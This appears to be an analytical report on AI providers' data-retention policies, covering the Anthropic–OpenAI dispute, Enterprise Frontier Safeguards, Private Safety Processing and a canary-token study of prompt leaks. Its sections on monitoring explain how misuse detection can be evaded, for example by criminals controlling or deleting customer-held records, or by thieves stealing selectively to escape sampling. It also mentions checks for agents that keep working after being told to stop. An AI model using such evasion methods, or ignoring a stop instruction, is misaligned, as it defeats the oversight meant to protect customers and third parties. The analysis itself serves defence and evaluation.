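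According to Anthropic, the rule's protections prevent its staff from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires storage. It also promised not to train models on the data and to use it only for safety. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy says that by July, eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

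Lawyers still had reason for concern despite these protections. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, and it decides what its systems flag. The documents also differ on whether 30 days is a maximum. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned coding platform, told customers that Anthropic would keep prompts for "up to 30 days", while Anthropic's current page on Covered Models gives 30 days as a minimum, followed by automatic deletion.

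### Which companies held back

Microsoft is the best-documented case. On 10 June, the technology site The Verge reported, citing sources, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention requirement. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) relays the report and identifies the concern as customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* pointed out that if Anthropic's systems flagged such data, an investigation could expose it to a rival company. Microsoft also ended its employees' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 30 June, but Windows Central says that decision was not directly related.

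Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to business customers through GitHub on the day of its release. The model was off by default and came with a notice about retention. By switching it on, an administrator acknowledged the retention requirement. Microsoft seems to have let customers make this decision for their own data while its lawyers decided what to do about the company's.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that other customers also held off, and that Amazon Web Services had warned customers their data would leave its "data and security boundary" if they opted into retention. According to Anthropic's instructions, however, data retained through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, stays with Amazon. The warning may have concerned a different service, or the arrangement may have changed. Either way, a bank that had approved Amazon as a processor would have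 had to find out which company would hold its prompts.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this decision and adds that many businesses declined to use the model.

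The evidence about Nvidia and Palantir is weaker. Both appear in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which summarises reporting by The Information in September. The article traces the issue to Anthropic's June change, but the worries it describes also involve OpenAI and are mainly that AI companies will train on customers' intellectual property. The two companies may therefore have restricted AI models for broader reasons than the 30-day rule.

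Palantir chief executive Alex Karp and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had warned in July that businesses could lose valuable knowledge by relying on the leading AI companies. Both companies sell their own AI products, so the warnings also served their commercial interests.

No published survey appears to have measured how many buyers rejected the rule. The broadest claim comes from an anonymous adviser quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026). The adviser described an "almost allergic reaction" among many companies and said the industry "totally rejected" the requirement. The criticism carries some weight because the adviser's company works closely with Anthropic, but one adviser's account doesn't establish how the whole industry reacted.

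Low use of Fable 5 would not settle the matter either, because a company could have had other reasons for not using it over the summer. In August, the blogger thezvi mentioned the model's "relatively low adoption rate" in passing in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The model was expensive, and its safeguards sometimes blocked harmless requests. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic also withdrew both new models on 12 June, three days after their release. A US government order affected the models that month. Fable 5 later returned to general sale.

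### What each side stood to lose

One argument for retention is that it helps protect customers themselves, since a bank has as much reason as Anthropic to catch a thief who uses the bank's access key against it. More capable models also make it easier to spread an attack over time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

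Anthropic also seems to have believed its own argument. In the August risk report, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the passage, in which Anthropic nonetheless called retention essential. A company that wanted the data only for commercial advantage would have had little reason to take that risk, since it had promised not to train on the data.

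Banks, hospitals and law firms still had good reasons to refuse. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality, and a stranger who reads privileged documents could damage the clients' legal position. Banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold reports about patients harmed by medicines. According to Anthropic, many customers said that strict rules govern who may see such material, so only their own staff can review flagged prompts.

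Whatever the access policy, attackers can also steal stored data and courts can demand it. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it never stored their data. A law firm could reasonably prefer ZDR to a promise of deletion after 30 days.

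Some objections overstated what the GDPR prohibits. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements. But the GDPR covers only personal data, and it does not forbid a processor from storing that data for a month. A European bank may find its promises to clients and its sector's rules harder to satisfy than the GDPR.

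The June rule gave Anthropic no right to train AI models on business data, so fears about training were also largely irrelevant. Rob Gregory, the security chief of the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that the risk of such training was "unacceptable". A buyer that already distrusted AI companies would probably have seen a new demand for its data as confirming its suspicions, whatever the contract allowed.

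### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's change

On 19 August, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention to eligible API customers for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system for finding misuse across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. Without naming Anthropic, it said some recent models had come with a retention requirement that conflicted with many organisations' obligations. OpenAI could still impose some retention on individual customers, so the companies differed less than the announcement implied.

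The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to change its own policy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, then appeared to confirm the plan on X. According to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, he wrote that Anthropic had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep the data in infrastructure the customers controlled. His colleague Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the system would arrive in the autumn.

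Anthropic officially announced the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Customers would hold the records in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems would check them. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

On the day it changed data retention, Anthropic also cut by 75% the charge for reusing information that Claude had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Willing quotes Anthropic describing the release as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

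Anthropic extended the temporary arrangement to Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. The public beta of EFS began later that month. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec wrote that EFS was available on platforms including the Claude Platform, Amazon and Google Cloud, and that Microsoft Foundry would follow.

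### What stayed the same

Willing's headline announced that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement, but the requirement remains for most business customers.

| Business customer | From 9 June | From 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Already allows retention | 30-day retention | 30-day retention |
| Has ZDR and qualifies for the exception | Must accept 30-day retention to use a Covered Model | Temporary ZDR on Fable models, then EFS |
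| Has ZDR but does not qualify | Must accept 30-day retention to use a Covered Model | Must accept 30-day retention to use a Covered Model |

Anthropic decides who qualifies for the exception, which it describes as for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. The request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing it does not guarantee access. A large bank can probably make its case through an account manager more easily than a two-partner law firm, although both owe their clients confidentiality.

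The temporary ZDR also covers only a customer's own internal business applications. A software company that sells a product built on Claude needs separate terms with Anthropic to extend the exception to the Frankfurt bank that uses the product. The bank can also face this problem without choosing one of these models itself. Forrester warned in June that any supplier could switch one on overnight, and advised companies to tighten the logging and retention terms in their DPAs for suppliers that use other companies' models.

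Real-time safety classifiers still check all traffic, and Anthropic reserves the right to modify or withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse. A bank that built its systems around Fable 5.2 with ZDR could become subject to the June rule again.

Even under EFS, customers have to store records somewhere that automated systems can examine. *Response to customer criticism* reported that, in August, the 30-day period was expected to stay and only control of the data was expected to move. After the September announcement, The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* described customers as storing the data under their own retention policies, so the required length may have become more flexible. In either case, Anthropic still maintained, as it had since June, that monitoring these models requires reviewing past requests.

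### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Customer pressure is the explanation with the most evidence, largely because the design of EFS closely matches customers' earlier complaints. Customers did not want another company holding their data, so the records stay in cloud accounts they already have. They also wanted only their own cleared staff to read sensitive material, so alerts go to them and no one at Anthropic has to review the content. It seems unlikely that Anthropic would have designed the system this way if its customers had been content with the June rule.

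The customers involved included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system and a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on conditions for using the models. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, said the company had spent hundreds of hours in talks, according to the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of CNBC's reporting.

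Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which chose the testimonials and benefits from looking responsive. But some of the customers supported it by name. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, as saying "We helped shape these safeguards". The press also revealed Microsoft's restrictions the day after the release, when Anthropic had nothing to gain from the publicity.

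Douglas's statement that the work was already under way is believable, although competition from OpenAI is the obvious alternative explanation. The rule had stood for ten weeks when OpenAI made its announcement. Anthropic's plan became public one day later, and its formal change came within two weeks. Douglas had a motive to say that the work had already begun, since Anthropic would not have wanted to look like an imitator, but nobody could have consulted more than 100 companies and agreed a design with three cloud providers in that time. The option of customer-managed encryption keys, which later became part of EFS, also existed by July.

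OpenAI's announcement is a more likely reason for the temporary ZDR than for EFS. The August reports of Anthropic's plan described a system that would arrive in the autumn and keep the 30-day period. The offer of ZDR in the meantime seems to have become public only in September. The offer is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that checking each interaction separately is not sufficient, because Anthropic accepted weaker monitoring for some customers on the same models for which it had called retention essential. It may have done so to stop those customers from moving to OpenAI before EFS was ready.

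A more favourable explanation is that Anthropic considered the gap left by its other safeguards tolerable for a few months but not permanently. It chose which organisations were eligible and may have judged that a well-known bank with its own security team posed little risk. It also kept the real-time classifiers, and its ordinary ZDR terms let it store flagged content.

Competition and customer pressure were connected causes. In Hirschman's terms, customers who complain have more influence when they can also leave. OpenAI already offered ZDR before August, but a bank could not be sure that the offer would extend to more capable models. The August announcement reduced that doubt, which probably made a threat to leave Anthropic more credible. Anthropic had warned in the risk report about competitors that "do not follow", which suggests it saw the danger before the announcement. OpenAI was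 also responding to buyers, and said its customers had asked for predictability about how it would protect their content.

The cloud companies had their own reasons to want a change. Amazon probably disliked telling customers that their data would leave its security boundary. EFS suits the cloud companies because, for Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. But there is no public sign that any of them threatened to stop selling Claude. They probably influenced where the monitoring runs more than whether Anthropic changed the rule.

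The fact that a design was already under way shows when Anthropic began to change course, but not why. Anthropic's own account suggests that customers' objections prompted the change. It says it introduced retention, found that many customers in regulated industries had difficulty with it, and "therefore sat down with customers" to design an alternative. If Anthropic had instead planned EFS before June, the 30-day rule would have been a temporary measure and the objections would have mattered less.

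EFS probably exists mainly because customers objected. OpenAI probably sped up the announcement and may well have prompted the temporary ZDR, though the evidence for OpenAI's role is mostly timing.

### What the contracts contributed

Existing zero data retention (ZDR) terms did not prevent Anthropic from excluding its new models from them, and no customer is publicly known to have claimed a breach. Customers' obligations to others seem to have mattered much more than their agreements with Anthropic. Anthropic reports that adding a trusted data vendor is a lot of work for a business because it has to notify all of its own customers and update its contracts, as well as meet internal rules on storage and audits.

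A software company that let Anthropic store its clients' prompts might have had to change its subprocessor list, announce the change and deal with objections. Even if few clients objected, that work would have been a reason to stay with an older model or try another provider. Data processing agreements and subprocessor lists can therefore affect a provider's safety design even if no one enforces them against the provider, because letting another company hold the data creates work for many buyers at once.

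The outcome only partly fits the earlier prediction that a provider is more likely to insist on monitoring when its customers lack a good alternative. Anthropic imposed its rule even though OpenAI already offered ZDR, but announced a change soon after OpenAI committed to keep offering it. Customers gained control over where the records are stored and who reads them, but Anthropic kept automated monitoring across requests. Willing concludes that business customers are beginning to influence how AI companies design their safety systems, which seems true mainly of the largest customers.

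The effects of the new retention terms can't be separated from those of other events. Anthropic changed prices and released a new model on the same day, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 that summer had already disrupted sales. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the compromise catches as much misuse as the original rule, because the company has not published detection rates for customers under 30-day retention, temporary ZDR and EFS. The people most exposed to an undetected attack, such as the patients of a hospital that doesn't use Claude, were not among the 100 customers.

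A comparison with a market where every leading provider required retention would be especially informative. If large banks still obtained an exception there, their bargaining power would matter more than the 2026 dates suggest. If they did not, their objections in 2026 probably worked because OpenAI offered ZDR.

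## How monitoring works when customers hold the records

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) both scan for misuse across many requests without letting the provider's staff read the requests. Customers can keep the records in their own storage, but software they do not control still reads the records.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

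OpenAI already checks each request from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). PSP also compares related requests, so it needs a stored copy. In August 2026 OpenAI described two places where the copy could be:

- On infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI still calls this ZDR, because it does not store the content itself.
- On OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.

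A key is the secret code that makes encrypted text readable again. PSP is automated, but it cannot find patterns in text it cannot read, so it must have some way to decrypt the records. OpenAI therefore promises only that none of its staff can read the content, which is weaker than promising that none of its systems can.

When PSP identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI might learn, for example, that an account shows severe signs of cyber misuse, but not which computers the requests were about. It uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff still do not see the content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

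The customer investigates using its own records. To appeal, it can choose to share relevant information with OpenAI. Sharing it could be awkward after a false alarm, because the most convincing evidence may be the confidential text the customer wanted to protect. A security firm might be able to show a contract authorising its tests instead, but a law firm would have more difficulty finding such a substitute.

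PSP also checks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by continuing to work after being told to stop. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, it is available only to eligible business and API customers. To combine it with ZDR, customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

### Private Retention

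Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", is a version of PSP in which OpenAI itself stores the content in encrypted logs. OpenAI can impose this setting on a ZDR customer for particular models.

OpenAI's documentation of its data controls does not specify who holds the keys to these logs and refers readers to a technical white paper. A bank should ask who holds them before it accepts the setting, because if OpenAI does, the ban on human review depends on OpenAI's internal controls. A bank that holds the keys itself may be able to cut off access.

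Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep only flagged content and a sample of other requests to its main text API. Sampling is better for confidentiality but makes slow attacks harder to detect. OpenAI does not give the sampling rate on that page, but if it sampled one request in ten, it would keep about four of an attacker's 40 harmless-looking requests, which may be too few to reveal a pattern.

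Only three API functions support Private Retention, and image generation and live voice are not among them. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can use Private Retention for patient data, even though OpenAI stores the data.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic now calls its older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from ZDR under EFS. With customer-controlled storage, EFS works roughly as follows:

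1. The customer sends a prompt and Claude answers it. The usual real-time classifiers still apply.
2. The prompt and answer go to the customer's cloud storage as what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data". Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.
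4. If they find a pattern, they create an alert record called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case and decides what to do.

Pogorelec adds that customers can feed Safety Cases into the software their security teams already use to collect alerts. An analyst at a bank could then see a warning about Claude next to one about a suspicious login. Leaving the text out of the Safety Case also means the analyst doesn't need permission to read client files.

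Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company could leave its data with Anthropic and turn off only human review. That would resemble OpenAI's Private Retention, except that the customer would have chosen it.

Some features do not work under these options. Under EFS with ZDR, Anthropic's API rejects new batch jobs and its hosted agents do not run. A customer that uses its own key with a Covered Model also loses structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a fixed format. A software company that depends on structured outputs may have to choose between them and control of the key.

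### Who operates EFS, and who pays

The cloud provider operates the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and on Google's own managed version of Claude. Anthropic presumably operates them on its own platform, on Claude Platform on AWS and on the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud, because it is the data processor on all three. Microsoft Foundry is not yet supported.

The choice of platform therefore determines whose promise the customer relies on. A bank that uses Bedrock has to trust Amazon's software and staff more than Anthropic's. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's staff may review flagged traffic from customers without EFS.

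According to the AWS documentation, organisations eligible for EFS have temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all traffic to those models for up to 30 days for automated checks. A bank that doesn't want Amazon to hold this traffic has less than four weeks to arrange its own storage.

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and transferring the records. Suppose a bank sends a million requests a day, and each request and its answer together take up 20 kilobytes. A month of records would fill about 600 gigabytes, and at two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost about $12 a month, plus the other charges. Long agent sessions could take up far more space, but the staff who investigate alerts would probably still cost more than the storage.

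### The four arrangements compared

The Stack reported that when OpenAI previewed PSP, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic remarked that the two companies had arrived at the same solution. The two systems are mostly the same in where the records are kept, but they differ more in who is told about a problem. OpenAI's announcement describes a signal to OpenAI, while Anthropic's describes alerts only to the customer.

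| | 30-day retention | Plain ZDR | PSP, customer storage | EFS, customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What monitoring can detect | Misuse within one request or across many | Misuse within one request, and perhaps patterns in stored classifier scores | Misuse within one request or across many | Misuse within one request or across many |
| Who can read the stored text | The provider's reviewers, in certain cases | No one, apart from content kept under exceptions | The customer; automated systems also process it | The customer; automated systems also process it |
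| Who investigates | The provider | The provider, usually without the text | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| Who can verify the privacy claims | Mainly the provider, though some Anthropic customers get access logs | Mainly the provider | The customer can check its storage, but not everything the monitoring software does | The customer can check its storage, but not everything the monitoring software does |

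The table shows what each design should make possible, but not how well any of them works. For example, a poor classifier would miss attacks wherever the records were kept.

### When someone steals an honest customer's key

Suppose the Frankfurt bank buys access directly from a model provider, and a thief steals its access key. Over two weeks, the thief uses the key to prepare an attack on a hospital, and each request looks like ordinary security testing. The requests go straight to the provider without passing through the bank's software, so they don't appear in the bank's logs.

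Under plain zero data retention (ZDR), the provider might notice unusual volume. But if its classifiers flagged nothing, neither the bank nor the provider could later find out what the thief had asked for.

With 30-day retention, the provider can compare the thief's requests with the bank's normal use. A reviewer can then read the thief's requests and warn the bank. The reviewer may also recognise the same methods in another customer's account.

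PSP and EFS should work well here, because the bank wants to catch the thief. The bank's staff know which employees are supposed to be testing software and can cancel the key themselves. They can also read the thief's requests, provided the system copies all traffic made with the key into the bank's storage. That would be an improvement on plain ZDR, under which the bank would have had no record.

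The bank still needs someone to read the alert. If its security team works office hours, a thief who begins on a Friday night could use the key all weekend. The provider could suspend the key sooner, and OpenAI at least receives a severity rating that could prompt it to do so.

An attack that uses keys from several companies would be harder to investigate because each company could read only its own records and the provider's staff could read none of them. Anthropic's announcement describes the need to connect activity "across time and accounts", but it does not explain whether EFS compares accounts that belong to different customers.

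### When the customer is the abuser

Criminals might set up a company, obtain access to an advanced model and use it to attack the hospital themselves. An alert sent to this customer would tell them that the monitoring had detected them. They would have no reason to investigate, and could change their methods.

Ordinary 30-day retention works best in this case because the provider's reviewers can read the evidence, and the customer cannot delete it or see the alert. Under plain zero data retention (ZDR), the provider has only real-time checks and any data that exceptions allow it to keep. Anthropic's exceptions are broader than OpenAI's.

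PSP falls in between. OpenAI's staff cannot read the criminals' requests, but the category and severity may be enough to suspend the account. If the criminals appealed, they could share only the records that did not incriminate them. OpenAI would not have to accept the appeal, and it could also move the account to Safety Retention and review whatever its classifiers flagged from then on.

EFS looks weaker in this case. According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer, whose "people take it from there". Anthropic probably also receives some information, because it can withdraw a customer's ZDR for misuse and would need grounds to do so. But OpenAI has publicly explained what it receives, and Anthropic's announcement includes no such explanation.

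Anthropic's documentation applies its two-year exception for flagged content to "ZDR or HIPAA arrangements" (HIPAA is the American health privacy law) but does not mention EFS by name. If the exception covers EFS, Anthropic could examine a malicious customer's flagged requests, but honest customers would have less privacy than the descriptions of EFS suggest. If it does not, a malicious customer could control almost all the evidence.

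Criminals could also delete the records or withdraw the key. A seal might reveal that someone had altered a file, but it would not normally stop the owner from deleting it. Anthropic could respond by cutting off access when records go missing. Its API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't meet its requirements.

How much this weakness matters therefore depends on which customers the providers accept. Anthropic confirms each organisation's eligibility for EFS, and OpenAI approves customers for ZDR. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals, so the weakness may matter little while these systems serve mainly well-known companies, but it would matter more if the providers offered them to everyone.

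### Customers take over the investigation

Help Net Security pointed out that customers using EFS have to staff the alert queue themselves. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar objection to PSP. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports his view that ZDR moves the burden of gathering evidence without removing it.

Anthropic replies that regulated customers asked to use their own reviewers, who already have the training and clearance for sensitive material. OpenAI also presents customer control as a benefit, and Gogia acknowledged that it had not claimed PSP would provide a full record for investigations.

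The reply is convincing for large banks, which already have security teams and may understand an alert better than an outsider would. It is less convincing for a small software company, which may have to judge, without the provider's experience of similar cases, whether the technical questions that triggered a user's alert amount to an attack.

The shift also affects people outside the contract. A provider that can read the requests may discover that the hospital is a target and warn it. Under EFS, the bank would probably discover this instead, and it might hesitate to tell anyone that a criminal had used its stolen key, for fear of liability or bad publicity. Some laws would require it to report the incident.

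Customers also end up with records they might not otherwise have had. A law firm that relied on its provider to store nothing would now have to protect weeks of prompts and answers itself. Many firms already keep such logs, and will probably prefer holding the data themselves to letting another company hold it.

### The provider learns less

Providers use real cases of misuse to improve their classifiers. Under EFS, Anthropic does not use the content to train models or classifiers, and its staff cannot read it to work out why an alert was wrong. If customers don't report back, Anthropic may not even find out that the alert was wrong.

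Voluntary reports could also mislead. Suppose EFS produces 100 alerts, 60 correct and 40 false. Customers may complain about false alarms more readily than they confirm embarrassing misuse, so they might report eight false alerts and two correct ones. Anthropic would see a false alarm rate of 80%, twice the true rate. If it made its classifiers less sensitive as a result, it could miss more attacks.

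Anthropic has treated retention as useful for improving its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by April 2026, two months before the 30-day rule, it had completed an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve those safeguards. The public roadmap does not quantify the improvement.

OpenAI partly addresses this by saying that customers can share information to support an investigation into verified abuse. Both companies can also learn from the many customers who remain under ordinary retention. That helps less if attackers behave differently in banks' accounts, or if the customers with the most sensitive work all move to EFS. Anthropic already had this problem on Bedrock, where Amazon does not share the content it retains, so EFS adds to a loss of evidence that began with sales through cloud platforms.

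### Checking that staff have no access

A customer that stores its own records can check some of the companies' claims, because it can see whether the files are in its account, who has permission to open them and when the monitoring software opens them. But it cannot see everything the software does with the text after reading it. Also, before the stored copy exists, the provider has to process the prompt in readable form to run the model.

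Encrypting stored files does not solve this. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* contrasts it with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that uses encryption to hide data from the rest of the machine while a program uses it. Even a provider with full control of the server should be unable to see the data inside.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such hardware can provide stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. One technique is remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running. A customer could compare this record with a version that an auditor had approved, and release its key only if they matched. If OpenAI added a function that let employees read prompts, the record would no longer match and the customer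 would withhold the key.

Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are especially difficult for misuse monitoring because a provider may need to change its classifiers within hours of discovering a new attack, yet each change would need fresh approval. Publishing the software would make it easier to check but would also show attackers what to avoid.

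Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions trusted execution environments or attestation, though OpenAI leaves technical detail to its white paper. Both companies publicly respond to doubts about staff access mainly by pointing to customer-held keys, restricted permissions and audit logs. These controls are useful, but customers can inspect only some of the logs and settings and must trust the provider or the cloud company for the rest.

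Independent assessors could check more than customers can. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If that work included PSP, the assessors could test whether staff can reach customer content, then publish the result without revealing how the classifiers work.

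As of 5 December 2026, neither company appears to have published detection rates, false alarm rates or an outside test of PSP or EFS. This is unsurprising for EFS, which entered public beta only in November. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September, so it should have results sooner.

Customers could produce some evidence themselves. With the provider's permission, a bank's security team could use one of its own keys as if it had been stolen, and measure how long the alert took to arrive. Testing for misuse by the customer itself would be harder, because an assessor would have to pose as a legitimate company, pass the eligibility check and then misuse the model while controlling the records.

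## Whether providers keep their promises in practice

Customers can rarely see whether a provider keeps its retention promises. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published a large test that did not need any provider's cooperation. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, reported the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

### How the test worked

From July to November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a web address, a password or a key to an Amazon Web Services account. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Security researchers call such bait a canary token. Anyone who used one revealed that they had seen part of the prompt.

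*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports tracing about 2,000 routes from customer to model. Some prompts went through aggregators, which pass requests from one interface to many companies that run models. Others went to marketplaces where the cheapest seller gets the request. A prompt can pass through several companies on the way, and each can read all of it.

### Three hosting companies with intruders

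Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from at least three companies that host models. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew about the attackers until Dragos told them. The companies were handling real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained about 200 Amazon keys. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) points out that some of the keys came from requests the company had rejected before any model ran. The attackers were therefore probably reading traffic where it entered the company's systems, so a promise to delete prompts after answering them would not have helped.

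Attackers tested some of the stolen keys within hours, then looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to create their own user accounts. Amazon recorded tens of thousands of requests made with the keys. If the keys had belonged to a real business, the attackers could have moved from its prompts to the rest of its data.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Constantin quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag doesn't help once an attacker is inside. An intruder can copy a prompt while the model is answering it, so the thefts do not prove that either company broke its promise.

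### Sellers who read the prompts

On one marketplace, sellers didn't need to break in to get customers' data. They offered models cheaply, turned on request logging and read what customers sent. Dragos traced some of these sellers to home internet connections. They opened the secret web addresses in a browser and typed in the passwords by hand, according to Cornelißen (2026), in the German article *Dragos*.

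One aggregator forwarded part of its traffic to this marketplace without disclosing it, so a customer could reach the marketplace without choosing to. Several hundred of the routes ran through a system the researchers could not identify. For these routes, a subprocessor list would have been wrong or impossible to write. If the prompts had contained Europeans' personal data, the customer could not have given the authorisation that Article 28 requires, because it did not know which companies were involved.

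### Requests marked for zero data retention

The clearest evidence of a broken promise concerns a Chinese AI developer. Its systems opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. This happened even when the prompts went through American resellers. Dragos's report did not name the developer, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos later identified it as MiniMax.

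*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a large aggregator, told users that someone had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests. The delay suggests that at least part of the prompts was stored, because a system that had discarded the whole prompt after answering could not have opened the links later.

MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that MiniMax has since turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the addresses from the logs. MiniMax also said that, apart from the opening of the addresses, it had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third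 parties.

If this is right, the provider broke its retention promise through a monitoring system. Checking links for malware is a reasonable security measure, but it conflicts with zero data retention unless the terms list it as an exception. A web address can also be confidential, since many companies share documents through private links that open for anyone who has them.

MiniMax's account may not explain everything. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) describes the parties that opened the links as unidentified. Cornelißen also reports that one secret link appeared in a company chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the request. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. If that link came from MiniMax's logs, people as well as automated systems had access to those logs.

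### What a used secret proves, and what silence does not

Each secret appeared in only one request, so its use is very strong evidence that someone or something on that request's route had read it, but it does not show which company was responsible. To work that out, the researchers had to compare routes. If requests leaked whenever they passed through one host, regardless of which aggregator carried them, the host was the likely source.

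Someone who tries a stolen key is almost certainly an attacker, but a security scanner or search tool may open a web address automatically. The delay before use helps show whether the data was stored or intercepted. A key tried after ten minutes could have come from live traffic, but a link opened after three weeks must have been stored somewhere.

If nobody uses a planted key, that proves much less than if someone does. A company could store a prompt for years against its own terms without using the keys in it. A thief looking for trade secrets might ignore the keys or recognise them as a trap.

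The test was good at detecting wholesale theft but much weaker against selective theft. Two million prompts spread evenly over 2,000 routes would be 1,000 per route. Suppose a thief copies 1% of the prompts on a route and tries one in 20 of the secrets in them. Each prompt then has a 0.05% chance of exposing the theft, and the chance that none of the 1,000 does is 0.9995 to the power 1,000, or about 61%. If the thief copied every prompt and still tried one in 20 secrets, the chance of escaping detection would be practically zero.

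Real thefts are less regular than this. The October attackers worked in short periods, so a team that sent nothing at those times would have missed them. The count of "at least three" breached companies may therefore be an undercount.

### How far the results apply to the largest AI companies

The study does not show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google broke a ZDR agreement. The confirmed thefts happened at hosting companies, and the worst behaviour by sellers was on a marketplace that competes on price. Moore advises buying directly from a leading provider, which he considers the option with the least exposure short of running a model oneself.

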